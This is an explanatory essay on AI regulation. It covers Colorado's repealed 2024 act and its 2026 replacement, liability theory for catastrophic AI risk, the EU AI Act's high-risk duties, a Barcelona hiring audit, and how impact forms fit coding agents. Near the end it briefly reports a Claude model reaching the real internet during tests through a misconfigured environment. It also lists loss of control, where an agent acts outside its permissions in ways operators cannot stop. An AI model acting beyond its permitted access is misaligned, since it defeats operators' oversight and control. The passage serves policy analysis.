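Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to litigate over AI laws. The AI company xAI sued to block Colorado's act, and the department intervened in April 2026. On 27 April the court approved an agreement that temporarily barred Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, from enforcing either the original act or a replacement. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the original act that summer.

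A working group had meanwhile drafted a replacement. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert dates the bill's deliberation to 1 May and its passage to 12 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that legislators had been trying to revise the act since 2024 and that the new bill had broad bipartisan support. The lawsuit therefore probably did not cause the repeal by itself, though it may have hurried legislators along.

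Colorado's 2024 act produced no evidence of its effects because it never applied to a decision, no assessment fell due, and the attorney general never brought a case under it. Some companies prepared for it and may have changed a few systems as a result, but there are no filings that would show whether they did. Fears about the act's cost are also untested.

### What the replacement kept

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates "automated decision-making technology", which need not be AI, when it materially influences a consequential decision.

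| | 2024 act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
| Risk management programme | Deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | At first use, then yearly | None |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes, and a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Reasons, the system's contribution, and the data used | Within 30 days, the decision and the system's role; more on request |
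| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Inaccurate personal data, but not scores or predictions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

The law firm Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) calls the new law narrower but warns that some of its duties may be harder to carry out because they attach to individual decisions. The clearest example is human review, which requires a reviewer who has training, authority to overturn the decision and access to the main evidence, and who does not simply default to the system's output. That definition would exclude an officer who approves nearly every recommendation, which is the weak point in Canada's rule about human decisions.

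The state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), a company deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable under these rules considers the potential harm to the consumer, the cost, the technical feasibility and whether qualified staff are available. A company that refuses a review must support its decision with specific evidence. Weighing harm against cost is close to Hand's formula, so some of the old duty's reasoning survives. But this reasoning now applies to one person's case after a bad decision, whereas the 2024 act would have applied it to the whole system beforehand.

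The new law does not require anyone to look at all the applications together, which someone would have to do to notice that the tool passes 35% of one group and 50% of another. A person reviewing one rejected application may notice a wrong date or an overlooked qualification, but not the difference in pass rates.

Older discrimination law fills part of the gap. The 2026 law confirms that developers and deployers can both be liable under that older law, divides fault between them, and voids most contract terms that would shift one party's liability for its own conduct to the other. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) expects this to make documentation and contracts central to compliance. A careful company may therefore test its tools anyway, but claimants will have to prove their cases without the yearly assessments that the repealed act would have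 required.

### Arguments over the new rules

The US Chamber of Commerce still thought the state was asking too much. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), it asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of companies' duties under them. The Department of Law had promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", and the Chamber pointed out that this promise would not bind the department later. The Chamber also objected that the department had not estimated what compliance would cost. That complaint is fair, but the Chamber gave no figures either for its own claim that some requirements are unworkable.

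Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, urged stronger rules instead, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing on 26 October. The best argument on their side is that the 2024 act made companies responsible for finding unfair treatment, while rights to notice and review leave that to the person who has just lost a job or a loan. Few people will request a review, and those who do cannot compare their treatment with anyone else's.

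The adopted rules reach many hiring tools. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of a manager who mainly interviews the candidates a tool ranks highest. The tool may have materially influenced the outcome even though the manager made the final choice. Government use is a larger gap. The law lists essential government services and public benefits among its covered subjects, but Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the department's October cover letter excluded state and local governments. If that reading holds, a Colorado county could run a model like Amsterdam's with no duty under this law.

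Any enforcement will start small. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take four-tenths of one employee's time. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court for an injunction, so its deadline would be 17 December 2026 if the count began on 19 November. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that the company might not file. According to Legal 500's account of the court order, the attorney general cannot pursue violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on such a motion. He might therefore never bring a case over violations in the law's first weeks. In early December the law was still due to take effect on 1 January.

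California's privacy regulations still require businesses to complete a risk assessment before processing personal data in ways that pose a significant risk to privacy, including some uses of automated technology for decisions about jobs, housing, education, credit and health care. Businesses that were already processing data in these ways when the regulations took effect in January 2026 have until the end of 2027 to finish their first assessments. The assessment weighs privacy risks against benefits and is not a bias audit.

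### Harms that no form lists

A duty of care can cover some harms that a prescribed test misses, such as age discrimination, which New York's audits leave out. Under Colorado's 2024 act, age discrimination was a foreseeable risk of hiring software, particularly after the EEOC's 2023 settlement. An employer that had never checked for it would have had trouble claiming reasonable care, regardless of what its forms said.

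But the duty covered only discrimination, however it arose. It did not cover the risk that a tool would reject good candidates at random or help someone build a weapon.

California's legislature tried to apply a duty of reasonable care to much larger harms in Senate Bill 1047, which it passed in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also included other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

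The bill required a written safety protocol and outside audits, but complying with these requirements would not have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. A court would have considered the quality of the protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. This seems better than Colorado's approach because a developer could not have relied on having completed the required documents.

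Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it singled out models by cost and size even though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. His objection to the threshold is reasonable, but his objection about use is less persuasive because a developer of a general-purpose model may not know the setting until someone has misused it. California's later SB 53 and similar laws rely mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

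Even under a well-drafted duty of care, a company may take too little care if it could cause more harm than its assets can cover, because others would bear the excess. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose an accident would cost $100 billion, and a $20 million precaution would cut its probability from 0.2% to 0.1%. The precaution prevents $100 million of expected harm, so reasonable care requires it. But if the developer has only $1 billion to lose, the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only $1 million.

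| Rule | What the precaution saves the developer | Assets at which a $20 million precaution pays |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability (it pays for any accident, careful or not) | 0.1% of $1 billion, or $1 million | $20 billion |
| Negligence (it pays only if it was careless) | 0.2% of $1 billion, or $2 million | $10 billion |

The developer skips the precaution under both negligence and strict liability. Negligence still gives it the stronger incentive, because a careful developer avoids liability altogether. On this reasoning, a duty of care should influence some companies that have too few assets for strict liability to do so. Very large developers may have enough assets for strict liability to influence them, although a disaster could destroy much of a company's value before any claimant collected.

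The legal scholar Gabriel Weil reaches a different conclusion in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He doubts that negligence law will do enough, because an injured person usually has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful system reliably safe, there may be no such precaution, and courts seldom treat the decision to build or release a product as negligent in itself. Weil would therefore make developers strictly liable for harm from especially dangerous AI activities.

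Shavell's calculation assumes that a judge can identify the $20 million precaution and check whether the developer took it. This is realistic for a known biosecurity test or a missing access control, but much less so when an AI system behaves in a way its developers did not anticipate. In those cases, Weil's argument seems stronger.

Strict liability alone doesn't solve the problem that a developer may not have enough assets to pay for a catastrophe, so Weil adds punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. For example, a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm has an expected loss of $100 million, but no court could collect the full $1 trillion. If the system would also cause about five smaller accidents, a court could add $20 million in damages to each, so that the developer would pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had money.

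Under the proposal, courts would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has not happened, with far less data than an employer has about its applicants. American courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so judges or legislators would have to change that rule. If a system's first serious accident is the catastrophe itself, there would be no earlier payments. Weil also suggests compulsory insurance, which would give an insurer a financial reason to examine a system before its release. The insurer would still need a way to estimate the same probability.

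## The European Union's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union has postponed its duties for high-risk systems but kept most of them, whereas Colorado repealed its duties before they took effect. The EU duties are part of the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, education, policing and migration. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system covered by these laws is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if the product law also requires an outside safety assessment.

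Suppose a software firm sells a bank a system that estimates how likely an applicant is to default on a consumer loan. Under the AI Act, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer, and each has different duties.

| Step | Who does the work | What they measure or record | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (Article 6) | Firm | Whether the use is on the list and whether an exemption applies | The public, through a database entry; authorities on request |
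| Risk management (Article 9) | Firm | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Authorities on request |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Firm | Gaps and biases in the data | Authorities on request |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Firm | Error rates, and resistance to faults and attacks | The bank, through the instructions for use; authorities on request |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Firm | Whether its own system and paperwork meet the requirements | The public, through a signed declaration; authorities on request |
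| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Bank | Whom the system could harm, how, and what the bank would do about it | The market surveillance authority |
| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Firm, partly with the bank's data | How the system performs in use | Authorities on request |
| Incident reporting (Article 73) | Firm | Serious incidents and their causes | The market surveillance authority |

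A market surveillance authority is the national regulator that polices products on sale. When a bank uses AI in lending, this is normally the financial supervisor. Apart from the database entries, regulators automatically receive only the bank's assessment and the incident reports. The loan applicant receives none of these documents, though the bank must tell the applicant that it uses such a system.

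### A delay of sixteen months

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The main reason was that the technical standards were late. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and standards are meant to turn such phrases into methods engineers can follow. Authorities presume that a provider complies if it follows an officially published standard. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council still described the standards as delayed. Member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules.

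The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) appeared in May, but the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission's AI Office still has to produce a questionnaire for the fundamental rights assessment. The July regulation kept that task but set no deadline.

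Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are unfinished. A provider would then have to decide for itself what "appropriate" means and defend that choice later.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. If the firm sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model to other banks after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private bank's system has no such deadline. This exemption means companies don't have to rebuild working products, but it also gives them a reason to keep an old design unchanged, even a biased one. Providers and regulators may well disagree about whether retraining a model on newer loans counts as a significant change.

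### Who decides that the system is high-risk

The firm classifies its own system. For credit scoring this is fairly easy, because Annex III lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness and excludes only those that detect financial fraud. The law firm William Fry reads the draft guidelines as covering such a system regardless of its other functions. If the score drew on unrelated information about someone's social life, the system might instead fall under the AI Act's ban on social scoring, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains.

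Under the draft guidelines, the system is still high-risk even if a loan officer makes the final decision, since human oversight is something high-risk systems must have anyway.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 6*, on the Commission's help site, gives four grounds:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
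- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things about them, such as their finances. This rules out the credit-scoring system, but a tool that copies figures from payslips into a loan form could probably qualify.

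The law firm Freshfields describes the exemption as one that providers "self-declare", but a provider that uses it must write down its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. New York requires less of an employer that considers its tool exempt. Authorities in the EU can also ask for the full reasoning and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

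The July regulation weakened this safeguard. To simplify registration, it removed the original act's requirement that the database entry include a short summary of why the provider thought its system was not high-risk. Providers must still state the system's purpose and which of the four grounds they rely on, but outsiders will find it harder to challenge a claim without reasons. The change seems to save providers little work, since they have to write the full assessment anyway.

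Registration also covers only providers that accept that their system is on the list. A company that believes its product is not a credit-scoring system, for example, would not register it.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

A system's "intended purpose" determines most of what its provider has to look for. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, it is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation are evidence of that use.

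Suppose the firm describes its product as a system for scoring salaried applicants for loans of up to €20,000. The firm then has to collect data that represent salaried people and test how accurately the system scores them. It has much less reason to test the system on self-employed people, whose income varies from month to month, or on mortgage applicants.

The bank may use the system on self-employed people anyway. The AI Act covers this under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The term includes innocent mistakes as well as deliberate abuse. A bank that has paid for one scoring system will probably be tempted to use it on every applicant, so the firm should evaluate that risk. The firm might block applications that list no salary or warn the bank that scores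 for those applicants would be unreliable.

The firm would find it harder to foresee a landlord persuading applicants to share their scores and using them to choose tenants. The firm would therefore have a better excuse for missing this use, although the excuse would weaken once customers reported it.

According to Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI systems*, the draft guidelines say a provider must describe a system's purpose consistently in all its materials and cannot use a disclaimer to avoid the high-risk label. If the firm's brochure promises a score for every customer, the intended purpose includes scoring self-employed applicants, even if its other materials state a narrower purpose.

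Systems that use similar data can also be classified differently because of their purpose. The AI Act Service Desk gives the example of software that matches people with public support services and fills in their applications. This software falls outside the entry on public benefits because it does not evaluate anyone's eligibility. Hans de Zwart wanted Amsterdam to build a tool that would find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That tool might also fall outside the high-risk rules if the city designed it so that it did not evaluate eligibility.

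An organisation that puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use becomes its provider. If the bank uses a household budgeting tool to decide on loans, the bank has to do the testing and paperwork in the table. The tool's original maker must normally help by sharing documents, known failures and access for testing. The maker is excused if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the tool into a high-risk system, even though such a disclaimer cannot settle the tool's classification. The bank would then have to test a system it did not build and might not be able to inspect.

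The AI Act also limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. This could leave out harms that arise when many customers use the same system. If ten banks buy the same credit-scoring system and it wrongly gives someone a low score, all ten may refuse that person a loan. Each bank would see only its own refusal, and the provider could argue that the number of its customers is not a design fault.

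### What the firm has to measure

Article 9 requires the firm to test the system before selling it, using metrics and thresholds the firm has set in advance. This should stop it from running twenty tests and reporting only the best one. But the act does not specify a metric or a threshold. The firm could compare approval rates or wrongful refusals, and Amsterdam's experience shows how much that choice can matter.

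Data are a harder problem for lenders because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If the bank used to refuse most applicants who had recently migrated, its records contain few such borrowers, and the ones it accepted were probably unusually safe. Article 10 requires the firm to look for such gaps and biases and to use data that are "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. It gives no method for finding out whether people who never received a loan would have repaid it.

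To test for ethnic bias, the firm needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which European privacy law treats as a special category of data. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council added to the act, lets providers use such data to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and no other data would work. Deployers may now do so too, but the article does not require them to.

This permission should allow some tests that companies previously thought legally too risky. But its safeguards will complicate outside checks. The organisation must not give other parties access to the data, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. An outside auditor might have to write the tests and let the organisation's staff run them, as the journalists did in Amsterdam. After the organisation deletes the data, nobody can check the result by repeating the original test on the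 same people.

Article 15 requires the firm to state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. One overall figure can be misleading. Suppose the system correctly classifies 97% of 9,000 long-term residents and 77% of 1,000 recent migrants. It is right about 9,500 of the 10,000 people, so the firm could truthfully report 95% accuracy even though nearly a quarter of the migrants received a wrong result. The act requires the instructions to describe performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", which gives the firm some discretion to leave this information out.

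The firm also has to make the system robust. A clerk might enter a monthly income in the box for annual income, or a fraudster might try to corrupt the training data. The clerk's mistake is probably much more common in a bank, and the firm can easily test for it by entering wrong figures.

### The provider checks itself

A conformity assessment is the EU procedure for showing that a system meets the legal requirements. For credit scoring, the firm carries it out alone. Its staff check that the firm's quality management system complies, examine the technical documentation against the requirements, and confirm that the design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. The firm then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark used on European products, and registers the system.

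Providers assess their own systems for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, exam marking, benefits and asylum, and no outside body has to run the system or read the documents before the sale. The only exception is biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces, where a provider may need an independent assessor. For AI in regulated products, outside involvement depends on the relevant product law, so a medical device may get an outside check that a credit-scoring system does not.

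The AI Act's recitals explain this partly by professional certifiers' limited experience with such systems, and present it as suitable at least for an initial phase. That was a practical reason in 2024, because an inexperienced certifier might have charged a large fee without being able to judge the documents it reviewed.

### Fundamental rights on paper

Article 27 requires the bank to write its own assessment before it first uses the system. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for nearly all Annex III uses. It also covers any organisation that uses AI for credit scoring or for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance.

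| Deployer | Use | Must it assess fundamental rights? |
|---|---|---|
| City employment agency | Ranking job seekers | Yes |
| Private bank | Scoring loan applicants | Yes |
| Private insurer | Pricing life insurance | Yes |
| Supermarket chain | Ranking CVs | No |
| Public water company | Safety system for the water supply | No, because critical infrastructure is exempt |

The most important omission is that most private employers do not have to write down whom a high-risk system could harm in their own workplace. A supermarket that uses a high-risk CV-ranking tool must still arrange human oversight and monitor the tool, and the tool's provider has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The GDPR will often require employers to assess the risks of processing applicants' data, which partly fills the gap.

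The bank's assessment has six elements: how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people the system may affect, what specific harms they face, how staff will oversee it, and what the bank will do if harm occurs. None of these requires the bank to run a test. The bank can reuse an earlier assessment in a similar case, including one from the firm, and since July 2026 it can copy in parts of its GDPR assessment. It must update the assessment if it thinks something has changed.

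The bank sends the completed questionnaire to the market surveillance authority but does not have to wait for approval. Public authorities, unlike private banks, also publish a summary in the EU database. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week period for equality bodies and others to comment, but Article 27 as adopted contains no such step.

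The European Parliament secured the fundamental rights impact assessment in negotiations, as the Commission's proposal had not included it. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, argues that the act pays limited attention to fundamental rights because it is mainly a product safety law. He calls the lack of a method for assessing risks to rights the "elephant in the room". Ferrigno and colleagues make the related criticism that, on one reading of Article 27, a deployer need only ask whether a use might break a specific legal obligation, so it assesses the effect on rights indirectly.

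That difference could matter for a credit score. A bank might end its assessment after finding no breach of discrimination law in refusing loans to people with irregular incomes. A direct assessment would examine how the refusals affect those people's lives, including whether they turn to more expensive lenders.

The penalty for a bank that skips the assessment is also unclear. The AI Act does not list Article 27 among the duties with EU-wide maximum fines, so the penalty will depend largely on national law.

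### After the sale

Article 72 requires the firm to collect and analyse evidence about how its system performs throughout the system's life. But the bank holds most of this evidence, including who applied, whom it refused and who repaid, and the firm may have only the data its contract entitles it to receive. The Commission had planned to impose a standard monitoring plan. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, it must now publish guidance and a template instead by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin.

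Under Article 73, the firm must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious damage to health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination resulting from a credit score could qualify. The firm must normally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, and sooner if someone has died or the disruption is widespread.

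These deadlines suit accidents that people notice. The firm might not become aware that a score is discriminatory until someone compares refusals by group, and the 15 days start only then.

### What a deployer's records can reveal

An audit in Barcelona gives some idea of what a deployer could find in its own records. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examines Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for employers. An agency analyst turns a vacancy into search terms, enters them into TalentClue, a commercial platform, and chooses a shortlist from the profiles it returns. The employer then interviews the candidates and decides whom to hire.

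The agency supplied about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. They included the candidate's sex, age, origin and education, the job's salary and contract type, and how far the candidate got. Galdón-Clavell divided the process into seven stages, from the arrival of a vacancy to the employer's decision. She then compared groups' selection rates for different kinds of job and compared the candidates with Barcelona's workforce.

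Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less even.

| Jobs or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
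| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did about as well as men for low-paid and part-time jobs, but worse for better-paid and full-time ones. The agency also matched women to vacancies whose minimum salary was on average €1,147 lower than for men. That gap appeared in 15 of 20 sectors and was statistically significant in 12, so women's choice of sector does not fully explain it.

Some of the other findings are less certain. The agency shortlisted 3.51% of non-binary candidates, compared with 11.89% of men, but the non-binary figure is based on only about ten shortlistings from 285 records. Spanish candidates did better than foreigners, but 14.5% of the records didn't list origin and none covered language skills. No candidates aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although people that age make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may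 have removed their records.

Galdón-Clavell argues that a New York-style audit would have declared the system non-discriminatory because it would have looked only at total hires. This seems overstated. New York's auditors measure whom a tool selects or scores highly, which is closer to shortlisting, and women in Barcelona were shortlisted less often than men in every age group. An overall ratio might still have passed the four-fifths threshold and hidden the lower ratios for full-time and mid-salary jobs. The hiring figures are also a weak basis for comparison because the agency did not systematically collect results after shortlisting.

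The gap fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate halved from about 18% to 9%. If both sexes' rates had halved, the gap would still have been more than three points, so women's relative position probably improved. The audit could not establish why. A single test in either year would have given a poor idea of the gap in the other, which is a good argument for monitoring after release. Galdón-Clavell's company, Eticas, has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the yearly figures support it.

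The audit needed five years of internal records, and even these could not show what caused the gaps. TalentClue's maker did not give the agency or the auditors its matching rules or any results of its own fairness tests. Nobody had recorded the analysts' search terms, the profiles the platform left out, or whether analysts had used its filters for sex and age. The records did not include candidates' skills or experience, and 24% lacked the candidate's sex. The software, the analysts or differences between the candidates could each have produced the gaps.

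The AI Act addresses only part of this problem. The platform's maker would have to give the agency instructions that state the platform's accuracy and limits, which is more than the agency had. But the maker might not know whom analysts shortlist when it tests the software, and the agency would write its Article 27 assessment without seeing how the software ranks people. The act also might not apply, because it covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and a platform that only applies filters set by a person might not count. Barcelona Activa did not know whether its platform made such inferences or only applied filters.

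### Is this self-certification?

Critics call the regime self-certification because the provider classifies its system, chooses the tests, judges the results and signs the declaration. This accurately describes the process before sale for most Annex III systems. It also fits Selbst's warning about firms left to interpret vague requirements. A lender that wants to sell its system quickly has little reason to choose a metric that makes the system look bad.

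Defenders can reply that others can check the provider's claims. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, and an authority that suspects a problem can demand it. The public database should contain the system's purpose, the signed declaration and, for most uses, the instructions that state its accuracy. Fines for breaching most of these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, far above New York's daily fines.

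Small companies face lower maximum fines because the lower of the two amounts applies to them. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000 for selling several banks a credit-scoring system that breaks the rules. Authorities can also order a bank to withdraw a system it depends on, which might worry the bank more than a fine.

Some of New York's audits show that outside assessors would not necessarily do better. The EU's documents would at least cover the choice of data and the system's design, which New York's ratios leave out. An investigator who found a gap like Barcelona's could use the documents to look for the cause.

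The defence holds only if authorities ask for the documents and understand them. New York's department missed most of the potential violations that state auditors later found, and the EU postponed its own rules partly because national authorities were not ready. If national authorities mostly wait for complaints, as New York's department did, the critics will be largely right. Random checks of registered systems, like those proposed for New York, would address their criticism better than higher fines would.

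The Commission can extend outside assessment to other Annex III uses without a new act of Parliament, after considering how well the internal checks have worked. It will have little evidence of their effectiveness before 2028, because no provider has to complete an internal check for an Annex III system until December 2027.

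## General-purpose models and the separate duties written for them

The EU's rules for high-risk systems start from a system's intended purpose, but a coding agent's purpose is too broad to be a useful starting point. A coding agent is a program, built on a general-purpose model, that takes instructions in ordinary language, reads and changes files, and runs commands on a computer, often with internet access. The same agent could repair a town's website or search a company's network for weaknesses.

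Canada's questionnaire, New York's bias audit and the EU's Article 27 assessment were not designed for general-purpose models, and none of the three would apply to most uses of such a model. Completing them for one anyway quickly shows how much of each form depends on knowing the use in advance.

### Three forms for one coding agent

Suppose a public agency licenses a coding agent for its 40 programmers, and an official completes all three forms honestly. The Canadian questions below come from *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). The New York questions come from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), and the EU questions come from Article 27 as the AI Act Service Desk reproduces it.

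| Form | What the form requires | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | The administrative decision the system makes or supports | None |
| Canada | The clients who would suffer the worst effects | Unknown |
| Canada | Whether the effects are reversible | Depends on the task |
| Canada | Who is accountable for the system | The head of software development |
| Canada | A log of changes to the model and the system | Yes, if the provider announces its changes |
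| New York | Selection rates and impact ratios by sex and race | None, because nobody has applied for anything |
| EU | The process in which the agency will use the system, in line with its intended purpose | Writing software |
| EU | The groups of people likely to be affected | Anyone whose computer the agent can reach |
| EU | The specific harms those groups face | Depends on what someone asks it to do |
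| EU | How staff will oversee the system | A named engineer approves risky commands and can shut the agent down |
| EU | What the agency will do if harm occurs | Cut off the agent's access, keep the logs and tell the people affected |

The missing decision greatly lowers the agent's Canadian score, because unknown answers receive the lowest score and the decision and impact areas are worth 60 of the 169 points. If the agent received no points in those areas and half the available points everywhere else, it would score 54.5, or 32%, which is Level II. It would rank as less risky than the benefits software in the earlier example, which scored 54%, largely because nobody can say in advance whom the agent might harm.

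New York's form is almost entirely blank because the city's rules apply to a "simplified output", such as a score or a ranking, that an employer uses to screen candidates. If a recruiter pasted 200 CVs into the agent and asked for a ranking, that use could need an audit. The official could also reasonably check whether the agent finishes tasks equally often for male and female programmers, but the result would not show whether the agent can break into a server.

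An honest answer to the EU form's question about affected groups is too broad to support a list of specific harms. Attempting one might still be worthwhile, because to write "anyone whose computer the agent can reach", the official has to find out which computers those are, and she may decide to disconnect some of them.

Requirements for a named owner, a record of changes, an incident plan and someone with authority to stop the system carry over to general-purpose models, because an organisation can meet them without knowing what the next task will be. New York's rule on auditors would also transfer well. An independent auditor cannot have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and during the audit cannot work for the employer or vendor or have a direct financial interest in either.

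Some of the Canadian questions that seem to apply to agents were written for a different kind of system. Officials must say whether they have a process for granting and revoking "access permission to the system", which covers the people who can log in. For a coding agent, it matters more which files, passwords and networks the agent itself can use. Another question, answered yes or no, is about malicious actors targeting the system, with fraud as the example.

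The closest match is a question in the form's privacy section about whether the system is closed off from the internet and other systems. But an official could answer it incorrectly in good faith. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that in one set of tests, Anthropic's model Claude reached the real internet because a testing partner had misconfigured an environment that was supposed to be simulated.

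Canada's Directive would not have covered those tests, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's March 2025 text limits it to systems in production and excludes those in test environments. The exclusion makes sense for benefits software, since nobody is refused a benefit during a test, but an agent with an internet connection can do damage while it is being tested.

### A threshold in computing operations

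Laws written for general-purpose models start from what a model might be able to do, whatever its use. Regulators can't observe that directly, so they first sort models by the amount of computation that went into training them. Engineers estimate this with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 20 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text it learns from) takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is just above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25, at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but well below California's threshold of 10^26.

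The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which partly answers Governor Newsom's objection that smaller models may be just as dangerous.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger, but it is hard to dispute, because a developer that rented a data centre has invoices. A New York employer has more room to avoid its testing duty, since it can decide that a CV score was only one factor among several.

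Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk four duties. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The article requires testing but does not name a particular test or set a result that a model must achieve.

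### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplied much of the missing detail. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts led the drafting of its safety and security chapter, which the Commission released in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. According to the European Commission, the chapter concerns only the small number of providers subject to Article 55.

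Signing the Code of Practice is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a provider may show compliance in other ways. A developer that signs commits to writing a safety and security framework, following it and keeping it up to date. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the framework is meant to set out how the developer will ensure that its models' systemic risks are "acceptable". The developer defines what is acceptable, usually as a level of capability that the model must not reach without stronger safeguards.

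The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** A model might help someone make or use such a weapon.
- **Cyber offence.** A coding agent might find and exploit flaws in other people's software, or help a person do so.
- **Loss of control.** An agent might act outside its permissions in a way that its operators cannot stop.
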